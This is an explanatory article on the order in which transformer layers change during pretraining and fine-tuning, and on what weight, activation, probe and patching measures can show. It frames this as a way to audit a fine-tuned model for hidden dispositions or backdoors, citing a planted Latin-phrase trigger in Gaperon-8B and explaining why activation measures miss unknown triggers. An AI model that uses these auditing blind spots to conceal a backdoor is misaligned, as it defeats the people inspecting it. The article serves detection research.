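# The order in which a network's layers change during training, and whether it shows where new behaviours are

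## What is a layer, and how can its change be measured?

A large language model is a neural network built from a stack of similar units, called layers, that text passes through in order. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, but the layers change by different amounts and at different times. Researchers have studied these patterns mainly to make training cheaper and to learn how networks acquire their abilities. The patterns may also help AI safety work by making it easier to audit a model that someone has trained further.

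Suppose an auditor has two copies of a model, one from before some extra training and one from after. The developer reports that the training taught the model to answer questions about tax law, but it may also have taught something else, such as a disposition or a backdoor. A disposition is a general tendency, such as flattery or deceit, that shows across many kinds of prompt. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing easily misses a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. The auditor can look inside the network instead, but there is a lot to search. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, already had 96 layers with nearly two billion weights in each. If new behaviours were in the layers that changed most, comparing the two copies would narrow the search to a few layers. Whether they are is an empirical question,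 and the answer depends partly on what "changed" means.

### Layers and the residual stream

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the terms most later work uses. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector, known as the residual stream, runs through the whole network. In Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model discussed again below, it has 4,096 numbers at each token position.

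Every layer (also called a block) has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts take their input from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and both add their result back to it. Writing x for the stream and f for everything layer ℓ computes:

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(x_(ℓ−1))

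After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the model's prediction of the next token.

Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a change to the weights of layer 3 alters the stream at layer 3 and usually at every layer after it. Layer 20 may have the same weights as before and still produce different activations (the values a network computes on a given input), because the stream it receives has changed. A difference in a layer's activations is therefore weak evidence that its weights changed.

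Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often give a layer's position as a relative depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. For example, layer 8 of 32 and layer 24 of 96 both have a relative depth of 0.25.

### The stages of training

Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset to adapt the model to a task or style. Safety training is fine-tuning that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Developers usually do it with example answers, ratings of the model's own answers, or both.

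Fine-tuning need not change all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Whoever runs the training also chooses which layers get these matrices. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, notes that placing LoRA late in the network, freezing the lower layers and giving each depth its own learning rate are all common. A plot of change against depth, here called a change profile, can therefore reflect how someone set up the training.

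### When, how much, and whether it matters

Three properties of a layer are easy to confuse. One is when it changes. To measure this, researchers save copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and compare the layer in each copy with the same layer in the final model. The layer counts as settled once its distance from its final state drops below a threshold and stays there. Researchers choose both the threshold and how to measure distance.

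Measuring how much a layer has changed requires only two copies of it, one from before training and one from after. The amount doesn't show when the layer changed, since it could reach the same total by changing quickly in the first hour and then stopping, or by changing gradually over a month.

A layer's causal importance is how much a behaviour changes when someone intervenes on that layer. A layer can be essential to a new behaviour even if its own weights never changed, because it processes the output of an earlier layer that did change. A layer can also change a great deal in ways that don't affect the behaviour. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on separating the amount of change from causal importance, and includes several of the measures below.

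### Comparing weights

The most direct measure of the amount of change is the relative weight change of a layer:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A ratio of 0.01 means the change is 1% of the size of the weights. The ratio can be calculated without running the model on any test inputs, which is useful to an auditor who cannot guess the trigger.

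The weakness of relative weight change is that it measures how much the weights changed, not how much that change affects the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, so rotating it, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In the extreme case, reversing the sign of every entry in the stream and of every matrix that reads from it or writes to it gives a relative weight change of 2, or 200%, at every layer, yet the model gives the same answers. Fine-tuning does not do this, because it moves the weights in small steps from where they already are. The ratio is therefore reasonable for comparing two copies from the same training run, but nearly useless for comparing two models trained separately. Even within one run, a small change in a direction to which later layers respond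 strongly can affect behaviour more than a large change in a direction to which they do not respond.

### Comparing activations

Researchers can also run both copies on the same inputs and compare their residual streams at the same layer. The simplest measure is the size of the difference, ‖h_after − h_before‖, sometimes divided by the size of the original activation. More often, researchers compare the arrangement of many inputs at once. Let X be the table of activations from one copy, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each entry of the stream. Let Y be the same table from the other copy, with both tables shifted so that every column averages zero.

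Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The formula measures how similar each pair of inputs is in the first copy, does the same for the second, and compares the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that they agree perfectly, so 1 − CKA measures the amount of change. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't affect the score, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two full-rank representations when there are at least as many columns as inputs, which is often the case in language models.

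Procrustes distance treats the same tables geometrically. After scaling each table to size 1, one looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings them closest and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖

It ranges from 0, for tables that are identical up to rotation, to √2, for unrelated ones. Billa used a fixed set of 290 inputs, averaged the activations over the tokens of each input, computed both scores at seven relative depths, and fitted a straight line through the seven points. A positive slope means that layers closer to the output tend to change more.

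Like all activation measures, that procedure detects change only on the inputs it is given. If none of the 290 texts contains the trigger, the backdoor never activates, and the profile records at most its side effects. Averaging over tokens also dilutes any change that occurs at a single position.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) identified further problems with CKA in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They proved that moving a subset of the inputs, even a single one, far enough in any direction can bring the score close to zero while every other input stays where it was. They also retrained an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while its table of CKA scores between layers approached a target they chose. They could make all the layers look alike, or all look different, while accuracy stayed at about 85.5%. The score can also be too high.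 The early layers of a properly trained network scored as fairly similar to those of a network with random weights, although their filters were plainly different.

These tests used image networks, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the distortions may not arise in many applications. They urge the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, which is the normal situation for an auditor.

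Other papers criticise CKA on different grounds. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a CKA test. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with a functional test that joins the front of one network to the back of another and checks whether the hybrid still works. It finds that the two measures can differ considerably, and adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. For example, a CKA of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of a representation was preserved.

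Procrustes distance has a somewhat better record than CKA, but the evidence is mixed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) scores each measure by how well it follows real differences in function, and on its vision tasks CKA and Procrustes performed about equally well. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports one comparison in which Procrustes generally followed changes in function more closely than CKA did, and another in which no measure was consistently best. Using both is sensible, although in Billa's 190 runs of ordinary fine-tuning they always agreed on the broad question of whether change rose or fell with depth.

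Li and colleagues add a measure for the attention part alone. For each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in a layer), they compare the distribution of attention over earlier tokens before and after fine-tuning, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This captures changes in where the head gets information, but not in what it does with that information.

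### Probes and the logit lens

The scores above measure how much a layer changed, but not what changed in it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as its language or sentiment, from the activations at one layer. If a probe for harmful requests is much more accurate at layer 15 after safety training than before, information about harmfulness has become easier to extract there.

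Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how this inference can fail. An accuracy of 87.8% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. One remedy is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report the gap between the two accuracies, known as selectivity. A more serious problem is that the probe is trained separately, after the model, so its success does not show that the model uses the information. In one set of experiments, researchers trained models on data in which a property was of no use for the task, and probes could still detect that property in the models.

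A failed probe can also mislead. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmless backdoor that Gaperon-8B's makers planted during pretraining, a Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. In the middle-to-late layers, probes trained to distinguish French from English mostly labelled the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the stream at the last token position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French. The probes were trained on only 30 pairs of sentences, so better-trained ones might do better, but a probe can still only detect what resembles its training examples.

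The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the network would make if it ended there. Li and colleagues used it to score each layer on a task before and after fine-tuning. The method works when intermediate layers represent predictions in the same format as the last layer, which they do not always do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that a model's representation of a feature can drift from layer to layer. The method is also biased toward later layers, because a low score at layer 5 may mean either that the information is absent or that it has not yet taken the form of an output.

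### Activation patching

Finding out whether a behaviour depends on a layer requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at a single layer and position with the stored one. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two prompts.

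Kulumba and colleagues express the shift as a percentage:

Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100

LD is a difference in logits, in their case the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens. The clean run is the one that shows the behaviour, and the corrupt run is the one in which they destroyed the trigger. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

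*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of patching determines what is tested. Putting a clean activation into a corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupt activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. Suppose a behaviour requires both components A and B. Restoring only one doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupt, so a test of sufficiency misses both, even though corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one restores the behaviour, but corrupting only one doesn't break it, so a test of necessity misses both. Such redundancy occurs in practice. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, then take over much of its work (about 70% in one case the paper cites), which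 makes the failed head look less important than it was.

Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that handle the difference between the two people, but misses those that deal with political leaders in general, since these do the same thing in both runs. It also matters whether the effect is measured in logits or probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences in logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) confirms on models of up to six billion parameters that the choice of metric and corruption method can lead to different conclusions.

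Patching every component in turn is slow on a large model. Edge attribution patching, which Li and colleagues used, estimates the effects from gradients. It multiplies the change in activation that a corrupted input causes by how sensitive the output is to that activation. Because this is a first-order approximation, Li and colleagues checked the components it picked with actual patching. Disrupting those components did far more damage than disrupting the same number chosen at random.

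For an auditor, the main limitation of patching is that it needs at least one input on which the behaviour appears, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor does not have one. Measures of change do not need such an input, which is largely why they are appealing as a substitute for measures of importance.

### A worked example with four layers

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how far the measures can disagree. Its stream is a single number that starts at 1. Each of its four layers adds w times the stream to the stream, which multiplies it by 1 + w. The weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. Fine-tuning raises the first weight from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged.

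| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.815 | 2.7225 |
| Stream after | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 2.97 |
| Activation difference | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.165 | 0.2475 |
| Relative activation difference | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Relative weight change | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 − CKA, over many inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery, patching the whole stream | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
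| Recovery, patching only what the layer adds | 100% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The activation difference is largest at the last layer, even though that layer's weights were not changed. The layer only multiplied a difference that arose in layer 1. When the difference is divided by the size of the stream, it is the same at every layer. CKA shows no change at any layer and Procrustes distance is zero, because the new activations are the old ones times a constant. Only comparing the weights identifies layer 1 as the layer that changed.

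The last two rows come from patching the fine-tuned network's activations into the original one. Replacing the whole stream after any layer fully reproduces the new output, because the stream already contains everything layer 1 contributed. Replacing only what a layer adds reveals layer 1's effect, but it also attributes a third of the effect to each of layers 3 and 4. Those layers pass the change on and enlarge it, so the figure correctly shows that the new output depends on them, but not that training changed them.

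Which layer seems to have changed therefore depends on the measure. In published profiles, late layers usually change most. If the measure is a raw activation difference, amplification alone could produce that pattern. CKA and Procrustes distance cancel uniform amplification, so a rising profile in either needs another explanation. Real fine-tuning also rarely produces the row of zeros that the weights show here. Unless the developer froze some layers, all of them change a little, and the auditor has to judge which changes matter.

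## In what order do layers settle during pretraining?

Training normally updates every layer at every step, so nothing in the procedure obviously makes one layer finish before another. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reported that, in their networks, the layers nearest the input reached their final form first. Researchers used to expect those layers to learn slowest. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) attributes this classic belief to the gradients that guide training, which tend to be smaller in early layers than in later ones.

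### The 2017 result and freeze training

Raghu and colleagues recorded each neuron's output on every input in a dataset. A neuron thus became a vector with one entry per input, and a layer became the space that its neurons' vectors span. To compare two versions of a layer, they first kept only the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each and discarded the rest as mostly noise. They then looked for pairs of directions, one from each version, that correlate as strongly as possible. The score is the average of these correlations ρᵢ, where m₁ and m₂ are the sizes of the two layers:

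ρ̄ = (1 / min(m₁, m₂)) · Σ ρᵢ

This score ignores stretching as well as rotation, a property that Kornblith and colleagues later designed CKA to avoid.

In their main experiments, Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network to classify the small images in CIFAR-10, and compared each layer at many points in training with its final state. Layers closer to the input approached their final state sooner, although the very top layers did not fit this pattern. In a recurrent network trained to predict text, lower layers also converged faster than upper ones.

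The researchers used this observation to develop freeze training, which stops updating layers one after another, starting from the input. In the convolutional network, each layer stopped updating at a point in the run proportional to its depth, so layer 3 of 12 would stop a quarter of the way through. A frozen layer still processes its input but needs no more gradients or updates. If every layer requires the same amount of computation, this schedule avoids nearly half the work of computing gradients and updates. It also improved accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs.

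Freeze training is better evidence than the similarity curves because it is an intervention. If the early layers still had something important to learn when they were frozen, accuracy should have fallen. But the later layers could adapt to whatever the frozen layers had learned, and Raghu and colleagues did not report a comparison in which the top layers were frozen first. The experiment therefore shows that early layers can stop learning early, but not that they have to learn first.

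A reviewer for the machine learning conference that accepted the paper doubted that the result was general, and asked whether the order simply resulted from the convolutional design, which gives early layers fewer weights (published reviews, NeurIPS 2017). The reviewer also noticed that the top layers' scores stayed fairly low until the very end and then jumped to 1, which suggested noise in their training.

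### Measuring contributions to the fall in loss

A layer that keeps changing may be learning or merely drifting. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, used a measure that can help separate the two, called loss change allocation. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. At each update, the method multiplies the change in a weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, then adds up the products over time:

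contribution of θᵢ = Σ_t (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (θᵢ(t+1) − θᵢ(t))

Suppose raising a weight by one unit would lower the loss by 2, and an update raises the weight by 0.01. The weight is then credited with lowering the loss by 0.02. A weight that moves back and forth without helping gets little credit. Exact gradients over a whole dataset take a lot of computation, so Zhu and colleagues estimated them from small batches. In a test on 10,000 sentences, the estimates ranked the parts of the network in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with a rank correlation of 0.905.

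Their networks were translation transformers, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Higher layers contributed more in the decoder, while in the encoder the first and last layers contributed more than those between them. To examine the 2017 claim, Zhu and colleagues also divided a training run into intervals, and found that higher layers generally contributed more than lower ones in every interval. They took this as evidence that the representations in higher layers continue to develop.

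The result is good evidence that the higher layers were still learning late in training, but weaker evidence that the layers learned in a particular order. If lower layers learned first, their share of the credit should be large at the start and shrink later. Instead, the higher layers were generally ahead at every stage. This fits a network in which all layers learn together and the higher ones contribute more.

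### Public checkpoints of language models

Most developers keep their intermediate checkpoints private. The main public ones used in this research belong to Pythia, a suite of models trained on the same text in the same order, and OLMo, from the institute AI2. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) tested the 2017 claim on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For each layer, they used CKA to compare what the attention part and the MLP each add to the residual stream at earlier checkpoints with what each adds at the last one.

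Earlier layers converged faster at every model size. The larger models also settled sooner, because more of their later layers converged early. A fifth of the way through training, the average score in the largest model was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise by that point, although a layer with a score of 0.8 can still change. They caution that they studied only one family of models trained on one dataset.

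*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) repeated the test on the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using a different measure. This measure describes each layer by a dictionary of activations taken from particular words in particular texts, and compares two layers by the share of dictionary entries they have in common. Early layers again converged before the end of training, while the others did not. The agreement is useful because this measure was better than CKA at recognising the same layer in separately trained copies of a model (88% accuracy against 69% on GPT-2 small). However, the checkpoints were 10,000 steps apart, so the comparison misses anything that happened within the first 7% of training.

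The order is less clear in other measures. *Layer by Layer* (2025) measured properties such as how much the activations compress a prompt. It also found that Pythia's earliest layers change very little after an initial phase, but the largest changes were in the middle of the network rather than at the top. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how many directions the activations spread over, and how evenly, in OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints. It found the same three phases of training at every depth. This is consistent with the other studies, because layers can go through the same broad phases together and still differ in how soon their details become fixed. But it means that the order is not visible in every property of a layer.

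*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a clearer exception in small networks with only a few hidden layers. Lower layers changed first early in training. In a later phase, when layers discard unneeded information, those nearest the output did so first, followed by the lower layers.

The unembedding, the matrix that produces the final scores, does not fit a simple bottom-up order either. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained a type of sparse autoencoder (a network that splits data into many features, few of them active at once) on this matrix at many checkpoints together. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, many features peaked between steps 16 and 128 of 143,000, and a substantial share then faded. OLMo-2-7B had few such features, but its earliest available checkpoint was at step 150. When the Pythia-1B analysis began at step 256 instead, 91% of features peaked at the first checkpoint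 and stayed at or above half of that peak, so the early rise and fall was no longer visible. Which part appears to develop first therefore depends on which checkpoints are available.

### Comparing weights in small transformers

All the layer-by-layer evidence from Pythia comes from activations. Two recent studies instead measured the cosine similarity between a layer's weights at each point in training and its final weights. A cosine of 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction.

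In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers to predict pseudorandom numbers, which look random but follow a hidden rule. In a three-layer model trained for 400,000 steps, the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) became usable first, and the deeper layers then changed more quickly.

Tao and Barkeshli also started a second run from a model already trained on a simpler generator. The embeddings became usable almost at once, the deeper layers began to adapt immediately, and the long initial period without progress became shorter. They attribute the faster start to the embeddings. This is plausible because the embeddings showed a similar structure for both generators. But the second run also inherited the other layers, so transferring only the embeddings would have been a cleaner test.

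Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained four-layer transformers on an artificial language, presenting the data in one of two orders, called curricula. They tracked each layer's attention weights over 20 runs per curriculum. In both curricula, the first layer's weights approached their final values earlier than the later layers' weights did.

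### Settling and usefulness

The activation and weight studies support each other, but both methods can create the appearance of an order. A layer's activations usually keep changing while the layers below it do, so SVCCA and CKA are somewhat biased towards a bottom-up order. CKA may also make early layers appear to settle sooner, since Davari and colleagues found that it can rate the early layers of an untrained network as fairly similar to those of a trained one.

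Comparing weights removes the dependence on lower layers, but a layer that hardly moves will look settled from the start. Suppose that during training layer A's weights move by a tenth of their original size and layer B's by twice theirs. Both move at a steady pace, in a straight line at right angles to their starting values.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with final weights, at the start | 0.995 | 0.447 |
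| Cosine with final weights, halfway | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| Share of the distance still to go, halfway | 50% | 50% |

If a cosine of 0.95 counts as settled, layer A has settled before training begins and layer B settles just after the halfway point, even though both have covered the same share of their path at every moment. Dividing the remaining distance by the total distance would remove this apparent difference, but Tao and Barkeshli report plain cosines, as do Bruijns and colleagues.

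The problem could well arise in real networks. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) cites work in which early layers stayed close to their initial weights while deeper layers moved further away. It also notes that early layers might stop changing either because they have reached a good state or because gradients no longer reach them. A curve of similarity to the final weights would look the same in both cases.

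The results also depend on which state is treated as final. Every layer has a similarity of 1 at the last checkpoint because it is compared with itself, and a longer run would end at a different checkpoint. Pythia's training also uses smaller and smaller updates over most of the run, so all layers change more slowly toward the end, whether or not they have finished learning.

How much a layer does is separate from whether it has settled. Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, studied a version of BERT, an early language model, that normalises the input to each part of a layer rather than the output. As pretraining went on, the upper layers came to pass on the residual stream almost unchanged. Zhang and He therefore skipped layers at random during training, the upper ones most often, which cut training time per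 example by 24%. Freeze training saves work in the lower layers instead. Both methods can make sense, because a lower layer may still do a lot after it has stopped changing, and an upper layer may do little while it keeps changing. When an upper layer adds little, the whole stream after it can look settled mainly because of what earlier layers put there. Diehl Martinez and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring only what each part adds to the stream.

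A model can also use its layers before they settle. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tracked how OLMo-2-7B learned to answer a question about one of several people mentioned in a prompt, using ten checkpoints from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. At the first checkpoint, the model's activations represented such questions by the person's name. Early in training, they switched to the order in which the people were mentioned, so that the question was in effect about the first or second person. Only later could the model use that order to retrieve the right fact. The pattern across layers settled last, so dating the ability by when that pattern stopped changing would have put it much too late.

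There is therefore fairly good evidence that early layers tend to settle first, at least in image classifiers and in language models of up to a few billion weights. The size of the difference is uncertain because the common measures exaggerate it. The freezing experiment avoids these measurement problems, but it used small image classifiers. Repeating it on a large language model, with a top-down freezing schedule for comparison, would be a much stronger test than another set of similarity curves.

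### Data seen early in training

If the first layers settle early, the data a model sees at the start might have a lasting influence on them. Bruijns and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Their artificial language describes people by details such as name, job and city, and five rules link some details to others. One rule requires anyone named Alice to be a builder. They trained one group of models on a balanced curriculum, in which 40% of the data broke the rules throughout training. The other group had an imbalanced curriculum, in which the share rose from 5% to 80% but the total amount of rule-breaking data was the same. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on data that followed the rules.

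After fine-tuning, neither group broke the rules much when generating sentences freely. But on prompts designed to trigger a single rule, models that had seen mostly rule-following data early on gave a lower probability than the other group did to completions that broke it.

Some models were pretrained on a reversed curriculum, in which the share of rule-breaking data fell from 80% to 5%. At the end of pretraining, they followed the rules better than models trained in the original imbalanced order. But fine-tuning helped them less, and afterwards they performed about as poorly as models that had seen 80% rule-breaking data throughout. The cleaner data later in pretraining had improved their behaviour without undoing the effect of the early data.

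Bruijns and colleagues connect this to the first layer. When they blocked its attention from the last word of a prompt to the word that triggers the rule, the models broke the rule more often. The effect was larger in models that had seen mostly rule-following data early. They suggest that early data shapes the first layer more because the layer is fairly stable late in pretraining. This explanation fits the results, but the first layer settled early under both curricula, so its timing alone cannot explain the difference between them. Freezing the layer at different points in training would test the explanation directly.

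In a second experiment, two-layer models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on examples in the prompt. Some models saw mostly copy-last examples at first, while others saw an equal mix throughout. Bruijns and colleagues then replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average. In the models that started with mostly copy-last examples, accuracy on copy-first fell to 2% while copy-last stayed at 99%. In the models trained on an equal mix, accuracy on both tasks fell, to 52% and 43%. The order of the data changed which components each task depended on. It also affected later training, since teaching a model to refuse one task interfered less with the other when the two relied on separate components.

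These four-layer networks are tiny. They have about 0.8 million weights, several thousand times fewer than the largest Pythia model in the checkpoint study, and a full training run takes less than three minutes on one graphics card. They also see the same 1,200 sentences repeatedly, whereas the Pythia models went through their data about one and a half times. Bruijns and colleagues say it is not yet clear how far the effects extend to larger models. Even if they do, the first of four layers is a quarter of the network's depth, so in a 32-layer model the lasting influence of early data might be in layer 1 or spread over the first eight.

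## Why do some layers learn before others?

At the start of training, many of the updates to a network's layers are zero or close to random. This follows from backpropagation, the method that calculates them, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards. In a simple stack where layer ℓ multiplies its input h_(ℓ−1) by a matrix W_ℓ, the gradient for that matrix is

∂L/∂W_ℓ = δ_ℓ · h_(ℓ−1)ᵀ, where δ_ℓ = W_(ℓ+1)ᵀ · δ_(ℓ+1)

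The gradient for layer ℓ's weights is the product of the layer's input, h, and its error signal, δ_ℓ, which measures how the loss L would change if the layer's output changed. The error signal reaches layer ℓ only through the weights of the layers above it. If one of those layers has weights of zero, nothing below it learns, and if their weights are random, the signal arrives scrambled. A layer also learns little while the input it receives from the layers below is noise.

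### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the effect takes an input of 1 and multiplies it by u and then by v. The output is uv, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The gradients are

∂L/∂u = (uv − 1) · v and ∂L/∂v = (uv − 1) · u

Suppose u starts at 1, v starts at 0, and each step moves both weights against their gradients with a step size of 0.1. At the start, the error uv − 1 is −1. The gradient for v is −1 × 1 = −1, so v rises to 0.1. The gradient for u is −1 × 0 = 0, so u does not move. In the second step the error is −0.9, so v rises by 0.09 to 0.19, while u rises by only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, to 1.009.

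| Step | u | v | Output uv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.009 | 0.19 | 0.192 |
| 5 | 1.066 | 0.412 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 1.172 | 0.645 | 0.756 |
| End | 1.26 | 0.79 | 1 |

The weight nearest the output, v, moves first because it starts at zero and the gradient of the other weight, u, passes through it. Being near the output is not enough by itself. If u starts at 0 and v at 1, u moves first. If both start at 0.5, they stay equal throughout, and if both start at 0, neither moves. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves a minimal model exactly and finds a similar dependence on the starting point. Each layer's initial scale and learning rate determine which layers learn faster, and in linear networks with balanced starting weights, all layers learn at similar speeds.

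One layer's lead over another can also be very short. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients. With its usual settings and the same step size, it would move u by about 0.074 in the second step instead of 0.009. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) finds that in two-layer linear networks, the best learning rates for the two layers differ after one step, but equal rates are locally optimal after two steps if the network is wide enough.

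### The two matrices in LoRA

LoRA has the same structure, since it adds a product BA to a fixed matrix. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) describes the default setting, in which A starts with random values and B starts at zero. The product is then zero, so fine-tuning starts exactly from the pretrained model. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so only B changes in the first step. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change.

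Starting A at zero and B at random values also leaves the pretrained model unchanged, but then A changes first. Hayou and colleagues found that the default works better on average, probably because it allows larger learning rates. The matrix that changes second may not need to change much. Hayou and colleagues also cite a variant that freezes A and loses little performance, and *HRP* (2025) cites a proposal to train only the matrix that starts at zero.

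An early LoRA checkpoint in which only B has changed therefore reflects the setup, not the training data. The order of B before A also applies only within each layer. In a pretrained model, the upper layers already pass back a useful error signal, so B starts changing in every adapted layer at the first step.

### Output before attention

In an attention head, the attention weights determine how much each token contributes to an average, and the output weights turn that average into a prediction. As long as the output weights treat all tokens alike, attending to one token rather than another gains little. Han and Ghoshdastidar formalized this idea as a theorem in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (October 2026).

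Their model has to decide whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol s. It has one attention head and a linear output:

f(w) = Σᵢ βᵢ · γᵢ(w) − 1

Here γᵢ(w) is the share of attention that symbol i receives in string w, and βᵢ is the output weight for that symbol. In the ideal solution, β_s is 2, the other output weights are 0, and s receives all the attention whenever it is present. The output is then +1 for strings that contain s and −1 for strings that don't.

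All weights start at zero, which spreads attention evenly, and training has three phases:

1. One step on the output weights, with attention frozen. Every positive example contains s, so β_s rises above the other output weights.
2. One large step on attention, with the output frozen. Since β_s now stands out, the gradient moves attention towards s.
3. Further training of the output weights alone.

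Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that this procedure brings the loss as close to zero as desired, whatever the symbol. They also proved that the opposite order fails, because after one attention step from evenly spread attention, even the best output weights leave a substantial loss for at least one choice of s. Training only one of the two parts also fails.

The proofs apply to training in separate phases. Ordinary training updates everything at once, and there the order has only been observed. With 50 symbols, the output weights separated first, then attention began to change at around step 31 and had nearly finished changing by step 127. Four of the five other tasks in the paper showed a similar pattern, but in one, even pairs, the output led only briefly.

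A task that required two different symbols to be present was a partial exception. Ordinary training reached 99% accuracy, the three phases reached 93%, and training attention alone reached 94%. This model's four heads started with random weights, so some may have favoured a target symbol by chance. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the order matters most in narrow, shallow models. If so, it may matter much less in large language models, which have thousands of heads.

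### Building an induction head

In a network with two layers, we can study the order in which the layers learn as well as the order of learning within each layer. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of characters in which certain trigger characters were followed by the same character throughout a sequence. That character changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look back at what had followed the trigger earlier.

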